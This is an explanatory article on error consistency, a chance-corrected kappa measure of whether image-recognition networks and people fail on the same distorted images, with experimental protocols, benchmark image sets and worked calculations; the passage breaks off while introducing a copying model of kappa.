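# Error consistency: measuring whether neural networks and people fail on the same distorted images

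## Why it matters which images are failed as well as how many

Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. An observer is any person or neural network that gives one answer to each image. Vision researchers use the measure mainly to test whether image-recognition networks fail on the same images as people.

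Suppose two observers each name the object in 100 pictures, and each gets 75 right. They may have failed on the same 25 pictures or on entirely different ones. Both have an accuracy of 75% in either case, because accuracy counts failures without recording which pictures were failed. Most real pairs of observers fall somewhere in between. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about six of the 100 pictures by chance, and the quantity of interest is how much the actual overlap differs from that number.

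Whether two observers fail on the same images matters when they work together. A person who checks a network's answers can correct a mistake only on an image that the person recognises, so a pair with separate failures can do better together than a pair with shared ones. The overlap in failures is also evidence about how the observers reach their answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy*, which introduced error consistency, that two systems with the same strategy should find the same individual images hard. An overlap no larger than chance therefore counts against a shared strategy. Shared failures do not prove a shared strategy, though, because different procedures can give the same results, as when two sorting programs return identical lists.

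### Familiar and unfamiliar images

In image classification, a network receives the pixels of a picture and returns one category from a fixed list. It learns by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of training images. The usual training set is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers test the network on other photographs from the same collection, which have similar framing, lighting and backgrounds. Networks and people both do well on such photographs. Their accuracy was around 96% in the 2020 comparison, which leaves few failures to compare.

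An out-of-distribution image has different statistics from the training images but still has a correct category. For example, a pencil sketch of a dog still shows a dog. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, explain that such images are of interest because of shortcuts, which are regularities that training and test photographs share and that a network can exploit without recognising the object as a person would. A network might, for instance, label boats by the water around them and score well on every photograph taken at sea. Only an unusual picture would reveal that it relies on the water. The main experiments use the following kinds of out-of-distribution images.

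| Kind of image | How researchers make it | What is left to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | A drawing of the object takes the place of a photograph | Outlines and some inner lines |
| Silhouette | Software fills the object with black on a white background | The outer contour |
| Edge drawing | A program traces the sharp changes of brightness in a photograph | Thin lines, inside the object as well as around it |
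| Stylised image | A style-transfer program repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting | The overall shape, under an unrelated surface |
| Cue-conflict image | Style transfer gives the shape of one object the surface texture of another | Two clues that point to different categories |
| Noise | Software adds random variation to the pixels | The whole object, under a layer of grain |
| Blur (low-pass filtering) | A filter removes fine detail | The broad layout of light and dark |

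Noise and blur come in graded strengths, and one type of distortion at one strength is called a condition.

The word "distribution" refers to the training images of a particular network, which makes it awkward in a comparison with people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite, controlled training set, so nobody can say in the same sense which images are out-of-distribution for them. *Comparative Vision Science*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that training on vast and varied collections has also blurred the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images for networks. A training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many greyscale pictures, but perhaps no cat with the skin of an elephant.

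### The kinds of network

Convolutional networks, the oldest design compared here, pass small filters across the image. Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The examples that come up most often are AlexNet (2012), VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layers onward.

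Other names describe how a network is trained, regardless of its design. Self-supervised networks learn from images without category labels. In a common version, the network learns to produce similar internal descriptions of two altered copies of the same photograph. Adversarially trained networks learn from images with small changes that an algorithm has calculated to make them fail, which makes them more resistant to such changes.

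OpenAI's CLIP network learned to match images to their text descriptions, using 400 million image-text pairs. The version in the 2021 comparison was a vision transformer, so it differed from a standard ImageNet network in design as well as in training task and amount of data. An unusual result for CLIP therefore does not by itself show which of these differences was responsible.

### Texture bias and shape bias

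Several findings fit poorly with the account, common for some years, that convolutional networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Networks could still classify images after researchers destroyed the overall shape but kept the surface patterns, and they did badly on sketches, which keep shape but lose texture. BagNet, a network that can use only small patches of the image, placed the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70% of the time with patches of nine by nine pixels.

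Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which the shape and the texture belong to different categories. They asked people and four convolutional networks to sort the images into 16 categories. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue, and a low share indicates a texture bias. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. It rose to 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised versions of the ImageNet photographs, where surface texture no longer gave the category away. The network's design was the same, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training images.

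Later work has weakened the conclusion that people drew from these figures. One problem is that the shape-bias score is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, observe that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, though it recognises far less of either. Across the convolutional networks they tested, on average only 20% of answers matched the shape and 30% the texture, even when the choice was limited to the benchmark's own categories, so half of all answers were left out of the ratio. Many of the images were hard for people too. The images also have texture in the background as well as on the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background substantially raised shape-bias scores across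 86 networks, although the shape of the object stayed the same.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dropped the conflict and instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs, recording how much of its original accuracy each observer kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when the picture was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, which breaks up the local parts of objects. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The texture figure deserves more caution than the shuffling figure, because by the paper's own measurements a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal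 in place.

People and networks do disagree about images like the elephant-skinned cat, but it is much less certain that networks rely mainly on texture in ordinary photographs. Either way, a bias is a tendency over many images, so two networks that both have a shape bias of 22% could choose the shape on entirely different pictures. Texture bias might lead networks to fail on the same images, but finding out whether they do requires comparing their answers image by image.

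### Single trials, chance agreement and averages

The case for comparing individual responses predates the networks. In *Consistency of auditory detection judgments*, a 1964 paper on hearing experiments, the psychologist David Green called for a "molecular psychophysics". Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Its usual "molar" approach predicted only the percentage of correct responses, while Green's molecular approach would predict a person's response on each trial. He also expected accuracy to stop being a good test of theories of perception once the theories had improved enough.

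People do not always give the same answer when a trial is repeated, which limits what such a theory can predict. In a typical two-choice detection experiment, a person gives the same answer to an exact repeat of an earlier trial only about three times in four, compared with one in two for random answers. So two people who recognise objects in the same way would still differ on some images. The usual standard for a network is therefore the human-human baseline, the agreement between pairs of people on the same images, rather than perfect agreement with a person, which would be the wrong target.

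Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, trace the measure of that agreement to a coefficient that Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two raters who sort the same cases into categories. Raters need such a coefficient because they can agree on many cases by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text, cites a panel that judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases, but two reviewers who each called 80% of cases appropriate without looking at the notes would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

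Error consistency applies kappa to two categories of answer, right and wrong. If one observer calls a dog a bear and another calls it a knife, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. A separate measure, misclassification agreement, measures whether the wrong answers match.

Researchers had begun to compare people and networks on single images before 2020. In 2018, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues reported more than a million trials from people and five macaque monkeys in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. The images showed 24 kinds of object, rendered by computer at random angles and sizes on unrelated backgrounds. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the observer then chose which of two objects it had shown. Convolutional networks reproduced the general pattern of which objects people and monkeys confuse, but they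 did not reproduce which individual images of an object were hard. Simple properties of the images, such as the size or contrast of the object, did not explain this mismatch, and simple changes to the networks did not remove it.

That experiment established the gap at the level of images, but its human data were averaged across people. Each of the 1,472 participants did only about 150 trials, and the researchers pooled them into one "archetypal" human. They also recruited five people who did about 53,000 trials each, and pooled those as well. Pooling gives a precise estimate of how hard an image is for people in general, but it hides how much individuals differ, which can be a lot. In a study of how observers group visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports kappas between pairs of people that average 0.489 and range from 0.150 to 0.812. A kappa of 0.3 between a network and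 one person would be lower than the kappa for some pairs of people and higher than for others.

Other work did not correct for chance agreement. *Beyond accuracy* criticizes a 2016 comparison by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck because its measure of consistency rises when both observers are more accurate. Two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same one. On such a measure, a network could appear to become more human just by making fewer mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues addressed both problems in 2020 by comparing each network with each person separately, on the same images, and correcting every comparison for chance. Researchers have since proposed variants, but the 2020 version is still the most widely used, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025).

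The central finding is that standard image networks, even ones with quite different designs, fail on many of the same distorted images. Their failures match people's far less closely, and people match each other more closely than they match the networks.

The apparent size of the difference depends on the comparison. *LAION-C* (2025) found kappas of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and networks, even for networks trained on web-scale collections, but on sketches a few networks with very large training sets had come close to the human-human baseline by 2021. Xu and colleagues find that the margin between people and networks changes with how hard the images are for people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low agreement in the original experiments to unequal accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves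 Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that as a network's accuracy approaches 100%, its kappa with people approaches zero, because it has almost no failures left to share.

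## Choosing the images and collecting answers from people and networks

The raw data for error consistency are a list of images and a record of whether each observer classified each image correctly. In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues require that all observers judge exactly the same images and that their accuracy be neither perfect nor at chance. Most choices in an experiment follow from these requirements or from the aim of making the task as similar as possible for people and networks.

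### The same images for everyone

Error consistency requires every observer to see the same images, so a large collection of existing human data could not be used. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) recorded 82,880 trials with twelve kinds of distortion. For each participant, they drew a new random selection of 70 to 80 photographs per category from a pool of about 213,000. This suited their aim of measuring accuracy, because an unlucky selection could not affect all participants alike. But any two participants saw few of the same photographs, so their answers could hardly be compared image by image. For the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues therefore collected new answers for all twelve distortions and showed every observer the same images.

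People and networks can also receive different versions of the same image. In the first half of the 2018 experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224. In the later experiments, both received 224 by 224 images. The file format also affected accuracy. In the low-contrast experiment, people were 2.7 percentage points more accurate when the researchers saved the images as lossless PNGs rather than JPEGs, which discard some information. The networks also improved.

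The photographs used for the twelve distortions come from ImageNet's training set, so a network trained on ImageNet has already learned from the undistorted originals, even though the distortions are new to it.

### A trial in the laboratory

Most of the human data in this field come from one vision laboratory at the University of Tübingen, and other groups have borrowed from its protocol. In the 2018 version, each trial takes 2.2 seconds. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to show the observer where to look. The image then appears for 200 milliseconds, and a patch of random noise, called a mask, replaces it for another 200. The observer then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and has to guess if unsure.

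The short presentation and the mask are meant to bring human processing closer to that of the networks. A standard image network processes a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The human visual system also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones, which may help with a difficult picture. Showing an image briefly and then a mask limits this feedback without eliminating it. The mask is noise with a balance of coarse and fine structure similar to that of natural photographs, which vision researchers regard as the most effective kind for limiting feedback.

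The 16 categories are five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). People could not choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a second and a half, and few know the names of its more than one hundred dog breeds. The categories therefore match the words people usually use to name objects, such as "dog" rather than "German shepherd". Each category appears equally often, so an observer gains nothing by favouring one, and random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. The images appear in random order.

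Before the 2021 experiments, each observer took an eye test, named all 16 icons and did 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures that did not appear again. A beep marked wrong or missed answers during practice. During the experiment, the only feedback was the observer's average performance after each block of 80 trials, so observers had little chance to learn how to recognize objects under a particular distortion. They could earn a bonus of up to 15 euros for accuracy.

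If an observer doesn't click in time, the trial counts as wrong. This happened in 1.9% of trials in 2018. A network always gives an answer, so each missed trial adds a human failure that may have nothing to do with the image.

The laboratory experiments use few people and many images, which psychologists call a small-N design. Between four and ten observers judged each set of images in the 2021 collection, and most of them did more than 1,000 trials. This design suits error consistency because each pair of observers must judge many of the same images, and because the researchers can control the screen, the viewing distance and the timing. The drawback is that the human-human baseline comes from few pairs. Four observers form only six pairs, and each observer belongs to three of them, so one unusual person affects half of the baseline.

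### From 1,000 classes to 16 answers

A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability to each of 1,000 classes, which the researchers convert into one answer out of 16 categories. They use WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones, to find the ImageNet classes that belong to each category. For example, all the dog breeds belong to "dog". The 16 categories cover 227 of the 1,000 classes, and the researchers ignore the rest. They average the probabilities of the classes in each category, and the category with the highest average is the network's answer.

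The 2018 study first summed the probabilities instead of averaging them, which favours categories that ImageNet divides into many classes. Suppose a network gives 0.4% to each of 100 dog breeds and 15% to each of two kinds of elephant. The sums are 40% for "dog" and 30% for "elephant", so the network's answer would be "dog". The averages are 0.4% and 15%, so the answer would be "elephant".

Averaging also has a justification in probability theory. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of training images for each class, so a network's probability for a class is approximately proportional to how well the picture fits that class:

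P(class | image) ∝ P(image | class)

If the classes within a category are equally common, the picture's fit to the category is the average of its fit to each class. Every category is equally likely in the experiment (1/16), so the one with the highest average is the most probable. Dogs appear less often in the experiment than in ImageNet, so the sum, which would be right at ImageNet's frequencies, is wrong here.

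Another option would be to retrain the network's last layer on the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this because retraining requires choices about data and settings that could influence the result. In ShuffleNet, a small network, the last layer contains more than half of the adjustable numbers, so retraining it would substantially change the network being tested.

### The 17 image sets

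The 2021 paper came with a public toolbox called model-vs-human, which contains the images, the human answers and the code for testing a new network. Five of its 17 image sets use a single manipulation. The other 12 apply a distortion in two or more conditions, one of which has little or no distortion.

| Image set | What the observer sees | Conditions | Conditions that count | Observers | Trials each |
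|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | Drawings | 1 | 1 | 7 | 800 |
| Stylised | Photographs repainted in the style of a painting | 1 | 1 | 5 | 800 |
| Edge | Thin lines at sharp changes of brightness | 1 | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| Silhouette | Black shapes on white | 1 | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| Cue conflict | The shape of one object with the texture of another | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,280 |
| Greyscale | Photographs with and without colour | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1,280 |
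| False colour | Colours replaced by their opposites, at the same brightness | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Power equalisation | The same mix of coarse and fine detail in every image | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Rotation | Pictures turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Phase noise | Random shifts of the wave patterns that make up an image | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Contrast | Contrast from 100% down to 1% | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1,280 |
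| Uniform noise | Random grain on a low-contrast greyscale picture | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Low-pass | Increasing blur | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1,280 |
| High-pass | Fine detail only, on grey | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Eidolon I | Scrambled structure, with local detail largely intact | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Eidolon II | The same, with local detail partly broken up | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Eidolon III | The same, with local detail fully broken up | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1,280 |

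The trials total 85,120, including 16,000 from the edge, silhouette and cue-conflict experiments, which members of the same group had already run. The paper's figure of 90 observers is the sum of the observers column, so anyone who took part in two experiments is counted twice.

The table also shows how many conditions count towards a network's benchmark scores. The toolbox leaves out the easiest condition of each graded distortion, because ordinary colour photographs do not test performance on unfamiliar images. It also leaves out any condition in which people's average accuracy is below 20%, because people who cannot recognise anything are mostly guessing, so their failures provide little information about the images. These two rules remove 12 and 20 of the 73 graded conditions, leaving 41. Recalculating the published scores from the raw trials requires the same exclusions.

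The remaining conditions differ in size, with 640 images each in the greyscale set and 160 each in the sets with eight conditions. But all 17 sets have equal weight in the overall average, so the 160 silhouettes affect it as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

### How long people should look at an image

Researchers disagree about the 200-millisecond limit. It makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes each image in one pass, but people might do better with more time. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, when they reported that the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of their image sets.

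Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested how much the time limit matters. They took three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object and rendered each one upright and in unusual orientations, without a background. They selected the orientations using EfficientNet, a convolutional network that had done well on this task before. The final set had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet recognised and 45 rotated ones that it did not. The observer chose between two names for each object. The wrong name was EfficientNet's wrong answer or, where EfficientNet was right, one of its next-best guesses.

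Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw each for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured squares followed each image. Everyone then judged the same images again without a time limit, taking about two seconds on average. The researchers also tested five image networks, but not EfficientNet.

| Observers | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
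| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. With only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell almost to the networks' level. If the networks were good models of the brain's first, rapid pass, people and networks should also have failed on the same images in this condition.

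At 40 milliseconds, kappa was significantly higher between pairs of networks than between networks and people. The networks also did much worse on the rotated images that EfficientNet had misclassified than on the others (54% correct compared with 80%), while people did about equally well on both. In this experiment, brief viewing lowered human accuracy to the networks' level but did not make human errors resemble the networks' errors. Because the accuracies were so close, unequal accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference.

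The size of the difference is less certain, for several reasons:

- EfficientNet's failures determined which images and which wrong names went into the test. Other networks tend to share those failures, so this selection probably raised the agreement among networks. Ollikka and colleagues checked that people with unlimited time were also more accurate on the images that EfficientNet had recognised, but that check concerns accuracy and not kappa.
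- No single person saw all the images, because each person saw each object in only one pose. For the calculation of kappa, the researchers combined the twelve people into four composite observers of three people each.
- The significance test treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although they come from only five networks and four composites.
- Guessing is a bigger problem with two choices than with 16. If people guessed whenever they failed to recognise an object, an accuracy of 70% would mean that they recognised about 40% of the objects and guessed another 30% correctly. Lucky guesses fall on random images and pull kappa towards zero.

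Not every system of the time showed the accuracy gap either. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles text and images, named 97.7% of the rotated objects correctly, close to the accuracy of people without a time limit. Ollikka and colleagues could not rule out that its training data included the objects, since computer models of them were available online.

The right viewing time depends on the question. A brief image with a mask suits a test of whether a network resembles the first stage of human vision. If the question is whether a person could correct a network's mistakes at work, people should have as long to look as they would have there. In either case, the human-human baseline must come from the same viewing time, because viewing time affects which images people fail on as well as how many.

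### Images that are still unfamiliar to networks

The model-vs-human images were designed to be unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet, but many newer networks learn from web collections in which blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures are common. If such a network does well on blurred test images, it may have learned a general way to recognise objects, or it may have trained on many blurred pictures.

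The developers of *LAION-C* built a new set of images for this reason. The name refers to LAION, a family of public collections of web images with captions. When the developers searched LAION-400M, they easily found images resembling the noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults of ImageNet-C, until then the standard test of this kind. They then designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web, each in five strengths:

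- **Mosaic:** a grid of other photographs replaces the picture, each matching the average colour of the part that it covers.
- **Glitched:** blocks of the picture slide sideways, and the colour channels move out of line.
- **Vertical lines:** short, bent line segments in the local colours replace the picture.
- **Geometric shapes:** between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles and stars lie on top of the picture.
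- **Stickers:** between 100 and 1,200 small pieces of other photographs lie on top of the picture.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares of the picture become much lighter or darker.

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, which networks normally do not train on. The developers sorted them into 16 categories, partly different from the Tübingen ones, and removed by hand any photograph that could belong to two. Each category has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears with six distortions at five strengths, for a total of 131,040 images.

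There are three pieces of evidence that these images are less familiar than the older ones. The first is the search just described. The second is that networks with high and nearly identical scores on ImageNet-C had much lower and more varied scores on LAION-C. Third, the developers used a CLIP network to describe the images numerically and calculated a statistical distance between collections. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

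The difficulty of the images is the weakest of these arguments, because an image can be hard without being unfamiliar. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, which would make it difficult for anyone to recognize. To show that the images were not impossible to recognize, the developers trained a large vision transformer on other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers, so most of the images still contain usable information. However, it reached only 14% on the strongest stickers. The experiment also shows how quickly a model can become familiar with a distortion through training, and the developers ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

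The developers largely followed the Tübingen protocol to collect human answers, but gave people much more time, with 2.5 seconds to look and two seconds to respond. They tested 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 did 600 trials each, 11,400 in total. Their average accuracy was 47%, so there were many errors to compare.

Every student saw different images, so each image has only one human answer. The developers combined these answers into a single list and calculated each network's kappa with that list. Because no image has a second human answer, nobody can calculate a human-human baseline from these data or judge how close a network comes to it. A baseline from the older image sets would not help, because the images and the viewing time were different. The list also mixes answers from 19 people with different abilities, and a network cannot match all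 of them at once.

Assigning the images differently would have avoided this without adding trials. The 11,400 trials amount to about six people for each distortion, with 300 images each. If those six had judged the same 300 images, every distortion would have had 15 pairs of people and 60 images in each condition. But the experiment would have used fewer different images, making the estimate of accuracy less precise.

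### Signs of bad data

One fault that can be spotted before calculating kappa is a fixed presentation order. People get tired and make more mistakes towards the end of a session, so if everyone sees the images in the same order, they tend to fail on the same late images. Geirhos and colleagues call such agreement "trivial" and recommend a new random order for each person. Networks do not tire, so a fixed order would raise kappa between people but not between people and networks, and would exaggerate the difference between the two kappas.

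Researchers cannot correct for a fixed image order afterwards. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), a study of the kind of sight that a visual implant might provide, showed every participant the images in the same order. Overall accuracy did not change reliably over the session, which the researchers took as a sign that there was no general learning or fatigue. The trend differed between the image-processing methods they compared, but they did not treat this as evidence of learning or fatigue, because the later images might have been easier or harder than the earlier ones.

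Uncontrolled viewing conditions have the opposite effect. A person who looks away fails on an arbitrary image, and such failures lower human-human kappa, which makes the baseline too easy for a network to reach. Crowdsourcing, in which people take part online from their own computers, brings in many more participants, but the researchers cannot check the screen, the viewing distance, the exact timing or whether someone is watching television. Geirhos and colleagues worked in a laboratory for these reasons. High rates of missed trials, or poor accuracy on undistorted photographs, are warning signs of inattention.

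Accuracy near the ceiling or the floor is the easiest fault to find, since you only need a table of accuracies by condition. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* recommends images that people get right about half the time, a much stricter standard than the toolbox's 20% cut-off.

The toolbox applies that cut-off only to people, so a network can be close to chance in a condition that is still included. Its answers then need checking, because networks often do not spread their guesses evenly across the categories. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture with strong noise. Two networks that always answered "bottle" would be right on all the bottles and wrong on everything else, so their kappa would be 1 even though neither had recognised any object.

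## Calculating error consistency when accuracies are equal

The calculation needs only arithmetic once every observer has judged the same images. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, so the method is the same for any number of categories. The images can be in any order, as long as two observers' scores can be matched image by image.

Suppose that networks A and B have each classified 160 images, the size of the edge and silhouette sets. Each got 120 right, an accuracy of 75%, and they failed together on 30. Four counts describe the pair completely:

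| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 120 | 40 | 160 |

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, here (110 + 30)/160 = 0.875. Chance agreement depends only on the two accuracies, p1 and p2. Independent observers are both right with probability p1p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so:

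chance agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

With both accuracies at 0.75, this is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. Kappa then follows from these two numbers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two networks, kappa is 0.25/0.375, or 0.67.

Network A has only 13 failures in common with a person who also got 120 images right. Both are right on 93 images, so observed agreement is (93 + 13)/160 = 0.6625. Chance agreement is still 0.625, so kappa is 0.10. Kappa differs this much between the two pairs even though all three observers are equally accurate.

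When accuracies are equal, kappa can also be calculated from shared failures alone. It is the observed overlap minus the overlap expected by chance, divided by the largest possible overlap minus the overlap expected by chance. Independent observers would be expected to fail together on a sixteenth of the images, which is 10, and the largest possible overlap is 40. The networks share 30 failures, so their kappa is 20/30, or 0.67. The person shares 13 with network A, which gives 3/30, or 0.10. With no shared failures, kappa would be −10/30, or −0.33, the lowest value possible at this accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* gives the range for equal accuracies as −1 to 1, but −1 is possible only when both observers are right half the time.

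At high accuracy, the lowest possible kappa is close to zero. Two observers who are each 95% accurate but share no failures have an observed agreement of 90% and a chance agreement of 90.5%, so their kappa is about −0.05. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues interpreted a kappa below zero as a sign of "inverse strategies". With only 100 images, that interpretation would be a mistake in this example, because two independent observers with five failures each would have none in common about 77% of the time. If both observers are right on every image, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

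The same observed agreement can therefore give very different values of kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Both said yes in 52 of those cases, and kappa was only 0.18. In an altered version of the data, the 53 agreements were 27 yes and 26 no, and kappa was 0.77.

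### Why researchers calculate kappa within each condition

Most of the image sets contain several strengths of the same distortion. Putting all the images into one table can produce a high kappa for two observers who have nothing in common except that they both do worse on harder images.

Suppose two observers each classify 90% of 100 easy images and 30% of 100 hard images correctly, and that their failures are independent within each condition.

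| Images | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Hard | 9 | 42 | 49 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Pooled | 90 | 60 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.375 |

In the pooled table, both observers have an accuracy of 60%, so the formula for chance agreement assumes that each has a 60% chance of getting any image right. But both are usually right on easy images and usually wrong on hard ones. The formula counts the resulting agreement as agreement beyond chance.

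To avoid this, Geirhos and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each network, person and condition in their 2021 comparison. They averaged the results over people, then over the conditions of each distortion, then over the 17 image sets. They calculated the human-human baseline the same way, comparing each person with all the others.

*More Accurate, Less Human* compares each network once with the share of people who were right on each image, instead of comparing it with each person and averaging the results. Across its 45 models, the two methods' results never differed by more than 0.013, so this choice matters much less than whether to pool conditions.

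An average kappa can hide large differences between conditions: 0.3 might mean 0.3 in every condition, or 0.6 in half of them and zero in the rest. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine ratings from several clinics, or from patients with mild and severe disease. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* develops a test of whether agreement is the same in every group, using AC1, another coefficient that corrects for chance. Readers of an image comparison should likewise check the separate conditions before relying on the average.

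### Shared difficulty within a condition

Calculating kappa within each condition removes the effect of differences in difficulty between conditions, but images within one condition also differ in difficulty. At the same level of blur, an elephant that fills the picture is probably easier to recognise than a knife on a crowded table.

*Homogeneity Test of the First-Order Agreement Coefficient in a Stratified Design* gives a formula for the agreement between two raters who judge independently but have the same probability of a positive rating on any given case, with that probability varying from case to case. If "positive" means "right", the formula also describes two observers who find the same images hard. Putting it into the definition of kappa gives a simple result:

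kappa = variance of the images' probabilities / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the observers' average accuracy. In the pooled example, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, their variance is 0.09, and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so kappa is again 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. If every image were equally hard, the variance and kappa would both be zero.

*More Accurate, Less Human* rewrites kappa as a rescaled covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. It describes kappa as a measure of "difficulty-alignment", meaning whether the same images are hard for a network and for people. When two observers have equal accuracy, kappa equals the Pearson correlation between their lists of correct (1) and incorrect (0) responses.

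In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) investigated how much shared difficulty can contribute to error consistency on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They trained versions of the convolutional network ResNet-18, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the learning rate or the order of the training images. Accuracies ranged only from about 66% to 71%, so unequal accuracy had little effect. Kappa was about 0.7 whether the networks differed in design or only in small random variations in the hardware's calculations.

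Thirteen of these networks were all correct on 48.2% of the photographs and all wrong on 14.3%. If the networks had been independent and every photograph equally hard, fewer than 1% would have fallen into either group. The researchers then removed the photographs that were easy or hard for all the networks, and many of the kappas fell to nearly zero. They concluded that the photographs' difficulty had hidden real differences between the networks.

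The drop in kappa probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers chose which photographs to remove using the networks' own answers. In the extreme case of two networks, removing every photograph on which both were right or both were wrong would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues correctly reply that two networks out of many can still agree or disagree on the remaining photographs, but the selection still lowers their expected agreement. This problem does not affect the high kappa before the removal or the large groups of very easy and very hard photographs.

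People could see some of the difficulty. When shown one photograph that the networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, people could tell which was which 81% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the networks' average accuracy was 64% on photographs with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. A photograph of several objects with a single official label can be hard for almost any observer to classify correctly, whatever strategy the observer uses.

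But difficulty also depends on the observer. If two networks both rely on texture, an image of a cat with elephant skin is hard for both because they share that strategy. A kappa that comes from shared difficulty is therefore compatible with a shared strategy. To find out whether the observers share one, researchers need to know what makes the images hard.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

A model from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* makes the difference between a kappa of 0.67 and one of 0.10 easier to grasp. In the model, one observer responds to every image. On each image, a second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, with a fixed probability c. Otherwise, the second observer is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the first.

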